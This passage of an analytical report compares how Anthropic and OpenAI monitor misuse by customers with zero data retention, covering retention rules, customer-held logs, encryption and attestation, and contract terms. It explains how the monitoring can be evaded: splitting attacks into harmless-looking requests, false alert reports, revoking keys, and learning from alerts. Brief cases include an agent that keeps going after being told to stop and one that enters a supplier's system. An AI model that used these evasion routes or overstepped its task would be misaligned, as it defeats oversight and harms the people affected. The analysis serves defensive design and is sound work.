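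There is also one documented case of someone using ZDR to hide. The platform behind the virus-research application served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It routed their traffic through the United States and used a ZDR service to conceal the content. Anthropic found out because a classifier blocked the application and because the platform's developers also used accounts without ZDR. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's users continued to reach Claude through what Anthropic calls "ZDR partners". Anthropic had a reason to publish the case, since it was defending its own retention requirement, but the case is still direct evidence of the risk with resellers.

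A company that follows the rules can also run an AI agent that misbehaves, such as OpenAI's example of an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. Vetting the customer doesn't address this risk, though the customer has good reason to look for such behavior.

On this evidence, ZDR reduces misuse detection only slightly when a company would pass the checklist for approvers and protects its keys. It reduces detection much more for a reseller or a product open to the public.

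The amount of misuse among exempt customers is unknown. Neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's announcement of its new monitoring gives a misuse rate for exempt traffic. Threat reports include hardly any exempt customers, but this is weak evidence of low misuse because their traffic is the hardest to investigate.

In its report, which covers cases up to August, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable models. From June, even ZDR customers had to accept logging on these models. This is only a small hint that vetted companies rarely cause trouble, because Fable also has stronger safeguards than older models and the logs covered less than three months.

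Without storing any prompts, providers could publish how often their real-time classifiers block requests from exempt customers and from everyone else. Those figures wouldn't capture misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests, but they would show whether exempt customers send fewer openly harmful ones.

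## When a developer withdraws the exemption for its strongest models

In June 2026 Anthropic decided to stop accepting these gaps in detection for its strongest models. Its 30-day retention rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5.

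Forrester noted that even customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements couldn't opt out. However, the rule applied only to the new models. A bank that had negotiated ZDR kept it for older Claude models, so the software it was already running didn't change that day. But it could no longer assume that the next model would come on the same terms.

### The rule from June to December

The new models were available on Amazon Bedrock for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke everyone's access, citing a US export control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Fable 5 was available again by 5 July, when a developer tried it for Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026), and it still required data retention.

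The first sign of a change came on 20 August, the day after OpenAI previewed its own system. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, had posted on X that customers would be able to keep the data on infrastructure they owned. On 1 September Anthropic announced this as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready.

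Meanwhile, Anthropic expanded the list of Covered Models to six, adding Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Customer-held storage became available on 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The public beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

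Thirty-day retention is still the default for all six models, despite some September headlines that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. Going into December, a business that wants Fable 5.2 can accept the default, get temporary zero data retention, or join the EFS beta and store the data itself.

Temporary ZDR is narrower than the ZDR customers had on older models. Anthropic offers it for the three Fable models and doesn't mention the Mythos ones. It covers only a customer's "own internal business applications", so a bank could use it for its analysts' assistant but not for a public chatbot. Software companies that build on Claude can pass it on to their business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the arrangement, and gives misuse as one possible reason. A company that builds something important on Fable under temporary ZDR therefore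 takes a bigger risk than one that never had it.

Anthropic hasn't published exact eligibility criteria. It describes the intended customers as organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic retain their data, so the description is not based only on commercial standing. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible customers. Others can request access through a form, though Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that this doesn't guarantee access.

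### Who can read the retained data

Anthropic's description of its safeguards has loosened since June. Under the original version, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could see a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers did this work, using tools that blocked exporting, copying and downloading.

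The current version still bars staff access by default and requires each exception to be logged. But it now lists a flag for "potential harm" as only an example of what can lead to human review, and it omits the word "serious" and the sentence about export and copying. Anthropic may well still use the same tools, but a customer that relied on the promise about export and copying should ask for it in its contract.

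The exceptions to deletion after 30 days have changed too. In June Anthropic said it would keep data longer if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. The current version replaces the safety investigation with a flag from an automated system, so a harmless memo could be kept longer without anyone deciding to investigate it. Anthropic's list of Covered Models still refers to a safety investigation. A customer should ask which wording applies and what happens to flagged content once a reviewer clears it.

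Anthropic also published a white paper in June on the security and privacy design of retention and review. According to Forrester, it covers how the data is used, the safeguards, and the cases in which Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. The July version of Anthropic's help page referred customers to the paper for the threat model (the attacks the design is supposed to withstand), but the current page doesn't mention the paper. Anyone using it in a security review should ask Anthropic whether it still describes the system in use.

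Eligible organisations can add customer-managed encryption keys, which they can withdraw, and logs that show them when someone accessed their data. These would be more useful to a bank than the default protections because the bank could check them itself.

### Turning retention on

Each platform has its own procedure, and the choice of platform also decides whose staff may read flagged content.

| Route | What the customer does | Where the data sits | Who may read it |
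|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through AWS | Turns on retention for a workspace | With Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Sets the retention mode to "aws_review" for a region or project | With AWS, in the region that processed the request | AWS staff |
| Google Cloud, version run by Google | Turns on retention for Claude | With Google Cloud | Confirm in writing (see below) |
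| Microsoft Foundry | Uses a separate Azure subscription if the existing one has ZDR | On Azure, if Azure hosts the model | Anthropic's approved reviewers |

On Anthropic's platform and on Azure, customers who want to keep ZDR for older models need a separate workspace or subscription for Covered Models. According to Anthropic, ZDR isn't available in any workspace or subscription that can reach a Covered Model. If a team turns on retention in its main workspace to try Fable for an afternoon, its requests to older models there lose ZDR too. On the Claude Enterprise plan, this applies to the whole organisation, and Anthropic offers to help these customers set up a separate test organisation.

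Claude Code follows the setting of the workspace or cloud account it runs in, so a company should check which one its programmers sign in to. Anthropic's ordinary enterprise chat product already stored conversations, so the rule did not affect it.

On Bedrock a customer doesn't need a separate project, because the setting doesn't change how AWS handles older Claude models. If the customer hasn't allowed human review, a request to a Fable model fails with an error and AWS stores nothing. A customer can set a policy that stops its staff from allowing human review anywhere in the organisation. InfoQ pointed out that changes to the retention setting can appear in AWS's activity records under a different source from other Bedrock events, so a security team's existing alerts may miss them.

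The Bedrock setting has changed meaning since June. At launch, customers had to choose a mode called "provider_data_share", and AWS warned that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Now AWS does the review itself, and Anthropic doesn't receive the content. The old mode still works, and AWS says it doesn't share anything under it "today". A customer that never changed the setting has still given permission for sharing, so AWS could start sharing later. Customers can withdraw that permission and keep access to the models by switching to "aws_review".

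AWS is less clear about how much its staff may read. It limits human review to traffic flagged by a classifier in its abuse detection rules, but says in its retention settings that staff may review "any request" to a Fable model. The difference would matter a great deal to a law firm, which should ask AWS to confirm that the narrower version applies.

Google Cloud's terms are similarly unclear. In July, Google Cloud required customers using Fable 5 to let Google share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic now says the retained data stays in Google Cloud. The two could be consistent if Anthropic examines the data inside Google's systems, but customers should be told whether it does.

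### How customers reacted

The angriest response came from Bedrock customers, many of whom had chosen Bedrock because the models' developers never saw their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, argued that without this separation Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". He also objected to the timing, because the setting went live at the same minute as the models and security teams had no advance notice that their companies' own developers could now send data outside AWS.

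Anthropic and AWS publicly contradicted each other about where the data went. AWS warned customers that the data would leave AWS's boundary, while Anthropic told the same customers that it would stay in their AWS environment. A compliance officer who read only one company's page could have approved or refused Fable 5 based on incorrect information.

For regulated customers, the problem was often that a new company would have access to their data. A hospital might have a business associate agreement with AWS but none with Anthropic, and a commenter quoted by InfoQ asked whether Anthropic would provide one for use through Bedrock. Others would have had to amend data processing agreements and update their vendor lists. A German user called the change a deal breaker and expected many European companies to feel the same. AWS later decided to do the review itself, which removed much of this problem.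 This suggests that the 30-day log was not the main difficulty for some of these customers.

Forrester raised a more speculative worry, that safety monitoring and government access were now "adjacent concepts", because 30 days was also the period in a White House order on AI companies voluntarily showing new models to the government before release. But that order concerned the models, not customers' prompts, so the matching number is weak evidence of a link. There is still a real, ordinary risk that a US court or agency will demand stored data.

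Two organisations are known to have limited or refused use of the models. CX Today reported that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use, even though it sold Fable 5 to its cloud customers. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified test, so Anthropic lost an independent test result as well as a user. The foundation's decision is easier to interpret than Microsoft's. Its private questions measure a model's reasoning only if no model developer could have seen them, so even a well-guarded log was a risk with no benefit to the foundation.

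Nobody has published a figure for the business Anthropic lost. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but doesn't name or count them. Usage figures for June wouldn't show how much was lost either, because the export directive took the model off Bedrock for about three weeks.

Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence. It announced a replacement 12 weeks after the rule took effect, and had discussed the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In Anthropic's announcement, the payments company Stripe said that EFS "will enable" it to use Covered Models, which implies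 that the original rule had made that harder. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and wouldn't have chosen any that were content with the 30-day log.

### OpenAI's narrower power

OpenAI has no general retention rule for its strongest models. It relies on powers to withdraw the exemption from particular customers, and the one that allows human review is called Safety Retention.

| | Anthropic's Covered Models rule | OpenAI's Safety Retention |
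|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | All, unless they have temporary ZDR or EFS | Those OpenAI notifies |
| Models affected | Six listed models | Those OpenAI specifies for that customer |
| Reason | The model's capabilities | A reasonable need to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity" |
| What the provider may keep | All prompts and outputs | Content that classifiers flag |
| How long | 30 days, or longer for flagged content | Not stated |
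| Notice | Took effect the day the models launched | In writing and in advance, with no minimum period |

Most customers would prefer OpenAI's approach. A hospital that gives no cause for concern keeps its exemption, and even when a customer is under Safety Retention, OpenAI stores only the flagged content.

OpenAI's approach is weaker than Anthropic's at detecting misuse. OpenAI has to suspect something before it starts keeping data, and a patient attacker who splits up a task may give it no reason to. Even then, it can't go back and read a ZDR customer's earlier prompts. The advance notice also warns the customer, which is useful if someone is using a stolen key but unhelpful if the customer's own management is responsible. Anthropic's rule avoids these problems, but only by storing data from every customer, including innocent ones.

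OpenAI's other power, private retention, is closer to Anthropic's rule because OpenAI can use it without suspecting anyone, although it excludes human reviewers. For two of its endpoints, OpenAI says this means keeping flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.

Either change could also affect where a customer may store its data. Storage in Canada requires an exemption, so a Canadian customer that lost its exemption for one model might be unable to use that model while storing its data in Canada. OpenAI doesn't say what would happen, so it's worth asking before signing.

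### What the contract should say

The suggested terms below are based on what went wrong in 2026. A large bank may get all of them. A small company probably won't, but it can still use them to decide which models to depend on.

The most valuable term requires a provider that ends ZDR for a model to refuse the customer's requests to that model until the customer agrees to the new terms in writing. Bedrock already works much like this. The term places very little burden on the provider, which can still act immediately if it sees a danger, and it keeps the customer from unknowingly sending client documents to a log. The agreement should come from someone with authority over data protection, since otherwise one of the customer's developers can give it by changing a setting.

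Refusing requests protects the customer's data but can still stop its product from working, so the customer also needs advance notice. Ninety days is reasonable to ask for when a model is already in use, with an exception for suspected serious misuse. The notice requirement should cover any change to an existing model's status. Anthropic has so far designated Covered Models when it launched them, but its policy doesn't rule out adding an older one. The customer should also get notice when temporary ZDR ends or when a different company starts storing or reviewing its data, as happened on Bedrock.

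A provider that withdraws the exemption should name the affected model and accounts, and keep the exemption in place for other models. The contract should state whether the provider may keep all content or only flagged content, where it will store that content, who may read it, and when the provider will delete it. If the provider withdraws the exemption because of suspected misuse, the customer should get enough information to investigate, a person to contact, and a date by which the provider will restore the exemption or explain why not. OpenAI's public terms for Safety Retention don't include any of these.

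The customer should name an older model that it can use with ZDR and get the provider to commit to keeping it available for a fixed period, such as a year. Otherwise, the provider could honour every ZDR agreement and still end the option in practice by retiring the eligible models.

How much a customer loses by using an older model depends on the work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Opus 5, which is not a Covered Model, completed 26.9% of a set of business workflows, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1. The gap was much wider on a set of scientific research tasks, at 29.0% compared with 52.6%. An insurer that processes claims might hardly notice the difference, but a drug company would. Fable 5.2 has since come out, so the gaps may now be larger. Customers should test the older model on their own work before they need it.

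Providers sometimes switch models themselves. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request about a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and AWS charges different rates for the two models. The contract should specify which model's retention terms apply to such a request. It is safest to assume that the stricter retention rule applies, because the prompt went to Fable first.

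Customers that have committed to spending a fixed amount should also be able to reduce that commitment if they can no longer use the model they made it for. A company that uses Claude through another firm's software needs these terms from that firm, because temporary ZDR that the software firm holds for its own internal use wouldn't cover its clients.

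## Monitoring content that the provider does not hold

Customers would need far fewer of these contract terms if a provider could look for misuse without holding the content. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) are attempts at this. In the main version of each, prompts and outputs are stored in the customer's own cloud account, the provider's software reads them, and an alert goes out if it finds a worrying pattern.

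Both systems still keep a log. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from an AI consultancy, points out that the log has only moved into storage the customer owns. The customer now has to protect up to 30 days of conversations, and an opponent in a lawsuit can ask for them, even if the customer is a law firm that chose zero data retention (ZDR) to avoid having such a record.

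### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began rolling the system out to API customers on 22 September, in phases. Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide, and together with OpenAI's own announcement this gives the following steps for a customer with ZDR:

1. Real-time classifiers check the request, as they do under ordinary ZDR. The system makes a record only if a classifier refers the interaction or a sampling policy selects it.
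2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response.
3. It writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage, on Amazon S3 or Azure, with an expiry date 30 days later. The customer must make sure its own clean-up rules don't delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If the customer has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record.
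5. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.

Without customer-managed keys, OpenAI's own key would presumably be enough to decrypt a record, so a bank shouldn't assume its key is always needed.

The first step limits what the system can find. An attacker might spread a task over 20 requests, none of which a classifier flags. If OpenAI sampled 5% of such requests at random, there would be a 36% chance that it stored none of the 20 and only a 26% chance that it stored the two or more needed to see a connection. OpenAI could do much better by sampling more heavily from users whose scores are slightly raised. Sampling can also put an innocent memo in the log, so the customer can't treat everything stored there as suspicious.

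OpenAI requires customers to configure the storage and meet further technical and operational requirements, which is easier for a bank with a cloud team than for a clinic with no engineers.

When OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a model without suspecting the customer, it falls back on private retention, which also uses Private Safety Processing but keeps the records on OpenAI's servers. Private retention is available on far fewer endpoints than ZDR, only the two main text endpoints and one called Decisions. A customer that uses embeddings or image generation should ask what would happen to those if OpenAI withdrew ZDR.

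It is less clear who holds the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI said it was working on a version in which it would hold the encrypted content itself but the customer would control the keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. In its current terms for private retention, OpenAI promises encrypted logs but doesn't say whose keys encrypt them, and refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper. The terms also allow human review where the law requires it, which suggests OpenAI expects to be able to decrypt the logs.

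Who holds the records and the key would matter under a court order like the one in 2025. If OpenAI holds the records and a working key, a court can order it to produce readable text. If the customer holds the key, OpenAI would need the customer's help to do so. If the records are in the customer's storage, OpenAI can hand over only its index and alerts, and the other side would have to seek the text from the customer.

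### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system appears to store all of a customer's traffic to the covered models. Pogorelec reports that the inputs and outputs go to the customer's own cloud storage, and that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of that traffic. Anthropic says these systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.

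One operation in Anthropic's September threat report shows why the window matters. It targeted about 50 organisations and used an AI agent that delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

When the software finds a pattern like this, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can fetch the case from its storage or through an API and load it into the software the team already uses to collect security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to open the stored conversations to find out what happened. The team then reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

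On Bedrock and Google's version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic runs them for customers who buy Claude on its own platform. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Wells Fargo's security chief on this arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

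Anthropic lets customers turn on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review independently. Using EFS therefore doesn't guarantee that Anthropic's staff can't read the data, and a compliance officer should ask which of the three options are on. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

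Customers on Bedrock may also face a deadline. In early November, before the beta opened, AWS listed 31 December 2026 as the last day of temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, after which it planned to resume logging all traffic to those models. AWS may have changed the date since then, but a customer that wants the log in its own storage should have that storage working before the new year.

### The designs compared

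| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Private retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Flagged content and a sample of other requests | Apparently all inputs and outputs |
| Where | Customer's S3 or Azure storage | OpenAI's servers | Customer's S3 or Google Cloud storage; Azure planned |
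| How long | 30 days | Up to 30 days, if the ordinary log period applies | 30 days, under the plan announced in September |
| Who holds the keys | OpenAI, and also the customer if it turns on its own keys | Confirm in writing | The customer, if it turns on its own keys |
| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, AWS or Google |
| What the developer's staff learn | Category and severity | Category and severity | What the customer reports back |
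| What the customer gets | Full alert | Full alert | Safety Case, without prompts or responses |
| Status | Phased rollout since 22 September | In OpenAI's current terms | Public beta since 23 November |

EFS should be better at detecting a task split into harmless-looking parts, because all the parts are available to compare. It also allows the past month of traffic to be rechecked with a new classifier. OpenAI's advantage is that it learns of an alert even if the customer doesn't report it. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, and its announcement doesn't mention a separate signal to its own staff.

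### How software can read what its maker's staff can't

Both companies promise that their employees can't read the content, although their software can. This sounds contradictory, because employees write and run the software.

The model needs readable text to answer the prompt, and the monitor needs it to check for abuse. Methods for computing directly on encrypted text exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model. The promise is therefore about who else can access the text while a program is using it, or afterwards.

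The usual solution is to encrypt each record with a data key, and to encrypt the data key with a master key that belongs to the customer. OpenAI describes this arrangement for another of its products. To read a record, the monitor sends a request to the customer's key service to decrypt the data key, reads the text in memory, produces an alert if needed, and discards the text. The provider's employees have no permission to make that request. The customer can log every request and can stop granting them.

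That is meaningful protection against a curious employee, but weaker protection against one who can change the program. Such an employee could add a line that copies the text elsewhere after the monitor decrypts it, and the customer's log would show an ordinary request from the usual program. The customer relies on the provider's internal controls, an outside audit and the contract for protection against this.

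RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes confidential computing as technology that protects data while a computer is using it, as well as in storage and in transit. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the machine. The hardware encrypts the program's data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when the program needs it, so even someone who has taken over the operating system should find only encrypted data.

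Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running on a remote machine. When the program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code, a hash that changes if even one character changes. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's key service releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one it has approved. If an employee has added a line that copies out text, the fingerprint won't match and the program gets no key.

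With both techniques, "our staff can't read it" becomes something the customer can partly check. But there are several things that they don't guarantee.

Attestation confirms which program is running but does not show that the program protects the customer's text. If the approved version attaches 200 words of that text to every alert as "context", it will pass attestation and still leak the text. Someone therefore has to read the code, and this would probably have to be an auditor whom both sides trust. Providers have good reason not to publish their misuse classifiers, because attackers could practise on them.

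The proof can also be stale. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit of a system that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, built with this technology. The auditors found that someone could replay an old attestation report on a new connection. Meta fixed this by including a fresh random value from each connection in the report. Of the 28 issues the audit raised, Meta fully resolved 16 before launch, partly addressed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones, with a published reason for each. This is a fairly good result, but the audit still found many problems in a system designed to be checkable.

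This kind of monitoring also requires trust in the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, often with physical access to the machine, which the provider or its cloud partner has. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks the technology could be a robust way to monitor AI while preserving privacy, but is unsure whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

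Software updates are a more everyday difficulty, because providers revise misuse classifiers often and each revision changes the fingerprint. If a bank examines every new version before approving it, its monitoring will lag behind the attackers, but if it automatically accepts anything the provider signs, it must again trust the provider. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that these techniques can improve safety and privacy together, and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges.

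Several published designs use confidential computing hardware. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system built on such hardware from AMD and NVIDIA, with attested connections. Tinfoil sells access to AI models on this kind of hardware, and its *Security and Privacy FAQ* says customers can verify that the code and model the company runs match what it has published. When Tinfoil checks its chat product for rule violations, it keeps the flags and conversation IDs but no conversation content from that check, which is a small working example of a safety signal. Anthropic has published a white paper on design principles for running models this way, covering hardware isolation, attestation and the remaining risks.

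OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention confidential computing or attestation in their announcements of Private Safety Processing and EFS, or in OpenAI's current terms. Their research doesn't show that the products use either. A customer should look for both in OpenAI's technical white paper and ask Anthropic about them. Until the customer has an answer, it should assume that the promise depends on access controls, keys, audits and the contract.

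The ZDR label does not imply that a service uses a trusted execution environment or attestation. Prem, another company that sells AI on confidential hardware, warns customers that its own ZDR mode has neither.

### A bank tests its own network

A bank has an AI agent check its network for weaknesses. On the first night the agent lists the machines it can reach. On the second it looks up a flaw in the bank's remote-access software, and on the third it writes a script that tries old passwords. On the fourth night it works out which of its actions the bank's security tools would record. The monitoring software connects the four sessions and raises an alert for a suspected cyberattack.

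If the bank uses OpenAI's system with its own storage and keys, OpenAI's staff can see which customer triggered the alert and a label such as "cyber, high severity", but not that the target is the bank itself. The bank's security desk gets the full alert and opens the records. Assuming the system selected enough of them, the desk finds the work order for the test and closes the matter internally within the hour.

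OpenAI still decides what to do about the account. It may use the signal alone to judge whether to act, and it hasn't promised to wait for the bank's answer. If it restricts the bank, the bank can appeal by choosing to share information with OpenAI.

A good appeal would include the work order, the dates and a signature from a manager outside the test team. The network addresses may do little to show whose network the agent was in, because companies everywhere use the same internal addresses, such as those starting with 10. OpenAI might reasonably ask for part of the transcripts, which describe the weak points in the bank's defences. The bank may then have to share some of its most sensitive information or lose its access to the model.

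The customer can avoid most of this by telling the provider about the test in advance and giving it the project, the dates and a contact who will answer at night. An alert that matches an earlier notice needs much less explaining.

With EFS, the Safety Case goes to the bank. The bank's team reads the transcripts, confirms the test and reports this to Anthropic, whose staff have not seen the text. Anthropic then decides whether to accept the report. If the bank uses Bedrock, AWS runs the monitoring and may also want an answer. Anthropic's announcement contains no appeal procedure, so the contract should specify what evidence is enough, how quickly Anthropic must respond, and whether the bank keeps access in the meantime.

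The alert could also have meant that the agent had overstepped, for instance by entering a supplier's system with a password it had found. The bank would want to know this at least as much as the provider would. Customer-run review works best in such cases because the people reading the alert have a strong reason to act on it.

### The same alert, caused by an insider

If the person running the agent is instead a member of the bank's security staff who plans to steal from its payment system, the sessions and the alert look the same.

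If the alert goes to a colleague who checks it against the list of authorised tests, the insider is likely to be caught. The bank can look at the insider's other activity, ask their manager and suspend their account that afternoon. Even with a full 30-day log, OpenAI or Anthropic would have had only the transcripts, which look like an ordinary test.

If the alert goes to the insider, the insider can mark it as a test and attach a genuine work order for a different week. A bank can prevent this by sending each severe alert to two teams that don't share a manager, such as security and internal audit. The insider also shouldn't be able to delete records or change the keys. Many cloud services offer storage that blocks deletion before a set date, even by an administrator, and the bank can keep its records there.

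OpenAI's separate signal is useful because it doesn't depend on the bank reporting alerts. If one user triggers a severe cyber alert every week and the bank always replies that it was a test, OpenAI can ask to hear from someone else at the bank. Anthropic could notice the same pattern only if the bank reported the alerts.

The new log also creates a risk of insider theft. A dishonest administrator at the bank could find a month of colleagues' conversations about mergers and redundancies in one place. Under ordinary ZDR, that would be possible only if the bank kept its own records of them. The monitoring software needs to read the log, but very few people at the bank do.

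### The same alert, when the customer is the attacker

The third customer is a security consultancy that is a front for an extortion group. Its agent is inside a bank's systems. The consultancy holds the records, controls the keys, receives the alert and writes the explanation.

Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI would have had only the scores for each request. With Private Safety Processing, it also learns that several interactions together look like a serious attack, and it can cut off the consultancy without anyone's permission. This is a real improvement, but the consultancy gets the full alert, which may show which of its actions triggered it. The consultancy can then adjust its methods and try again from another account.

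The consultancy can also lie in its appeal. It might send two harmless transcripts and leave out the third, or edit them all. OpenAI's index should show that a record is missing. If OpenAI also kept a fingerprint of each record, taken before the record left its systems, it could tell whether a transcript had been edited. To detect a forged letter from a supposed client authorising the test, OpenAI would have to contact the owner of the target network, using contact details that didn't come from the consultancy.

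OpenAI's strongest leverage is that it can withhold the model. It could treat a severe alert as unresolved, and block the customer's access to its strongest models, until the customer supplies evidence. This would be hard on an honest law firm that can't share privileged documents, even to defend itself. An independent reviewer, chosen in advance by the firm and OpenAI, could help by reading the records on the firm's premises and giving OpenAI only a conclusion. Neither company has announced such a service.

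EFS looks weaker against this customer. The consultancy receives a Safety Case and reports a false alarm. If Anthropic has no other signal, it has little reason to doubt the report, and the consultancy has learned that its activity is detectable. The 30-day log with Anthropic's own reviewers is much safer here. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organisations, and the safety of the design seems to depend heavily on choosing those organisations well. Anthropic is also working to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers, which will make the choice harder.

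An honest company has a milder version of the same conflict of interest. If it admits misuse, it could lose access to the model, have to notify a regulator and embarrass whoever approved the project. The analyst who reviews the alert may work for that person. Banks sometimes act against their commercial interests when they report suspicious transactions by their own customers. US law requires those reports and examiners check that banks make them, but nobody checks how a company closes its AI alerts.

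A provider could reduce the problem by requiring the customer to give a written reason for every severe alert it closes and to name a reviewer from outside the team involved. An auditor could then check a few of these at random each year. The best design would probably keep all the traffic in the customer's storage, as Anthropic does, and send the provider a category and severity that the customer can't suppress, as OpenAI does.

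### Failures to check for

A company-wide rule that deletes files after seven days would quietly remove most of the monitoring window. So would a permissions change that stops the provider's software from writing to the storage. The customer should ask whether the model stops answering when a write fails or continues without monitoring. Stopping is safer for the strongest models, but it means a storage fault can take the customer's product offline. The customer and provider should also regularly compare the provider's index with the files in storage, since neither can find a gap from its own records alone.

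**Withdrawn keys.** Rotating a key means encrypting new data with a new key while the old data stays readable. Revoking a key removes access to the older data as well, as OpenAI explains for its other product. A bank that revokes a key when it meant to rotate it would make up to a month of records unreadable to the monitor. An attacker could revoke a key deliberately an hour after receiving an alert. Customers need the power to revoke, for example if they suspect a break-in at the provider. A provider could reasonably respond to a revocation by pausing access to its strongest models until a named contact explains it.

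When a classifier raises a false alarm, it is hard to find out why, because the provider's staff can't see the text that triggered it and the customer, who has the text, doesn't have the classifier. Anthropic also promises not to train its classifiers on this data, so the same mistake may keep recurring. One remedy is for the customer to invent an example that triggers the same alert and send the provider that instead of the real text.

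The number of false alarms matters too. At the 1.5% rate from Brown and colleagues' larger test, a bank with 10,000 conversations a day would get 150 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 37 hours, or a full working day for five analysts. Providers will presumably set much higher alert thresholds and miss more attacks as a result. Before joining, a customer should ask for the alert rate among existing customers of a similar size.

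Monitoring that examines each customer's data separately can miss abuse spread across several customers. The activist who switched between stolen keys could split one campaign across five companies' accounts, and the fifth held in each company's storage might not be enough to trigger an alert. Both providers say they want to detect patterns across accounts, but they don't explain in their announcements whether the software compares different customers' content. To do that, the software would need to open several companies' storage at once or keep some derived data centrally, and a customer such as a bank might object to either.

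Cloud arrangements further divide the evidence of abuse between companies. When AWS runs the safeguards on Bedrock and the data stays there, Anthropic can't compare it with traffic on its own platform, so an attacker who uses both would look like two smaller attackers. Providers could still exchange limited facts, such as the IP address from which a stolen key was used. A customer that finds an intruder in its account can help by telling the provider which key, addresses and dates were involved, without sharing any prompts.

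## Whether safety frameworks hold for exempt customers

A developer that releases a dangerous model publishes its reasons for thinking the safeguards are good enough. These appear in its safety framework, in the model's system card (which describes its tests and safeguards), and sometimes in a separate risk report. These documents usually describe one set of safeguards, but an exempt customer gets a different set. Anyone who grants or relies on an exemption therefore needs to know whether the published reasons still apply.

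### A test in five steps

1. Find the sentence that relies on monitoring. It may use another term, such as "detection", "enforcement" or "threat intelligence".
2. Decide whether it means real-time checks or stored data. A check that can stop a reply doesn't need a log. "Offline" and "asynchronous" usually mean that software or people examine a copy later.
3. Find out which customers and platforms it covers, and how much of their traffic. A monitor that samples one request in 500 covers very little.
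4. Identify what replaces the stored-data checks for exempt customers. It could be stricter blocking, monitoring in the customer's own cloud, vetting, or nothing.
5. Ask how the developer tested the replacement. A good test gives the monitor only what it would have under the exemption, and then has people try to get past it.

If the sentence relies on stored data and nothing replaces that data, the developer's argument may still hold for exempt customers. But it then depends on the other safeguards alone, and the developer should say so.

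Anthropic has published some answers of this kind about its own employees' use of Claude. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors check 25% of the riskier actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that uses tools. A tester from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that a second filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems. An approver would want the same figures for exempt customers' traffic.

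### Anthropic's policy

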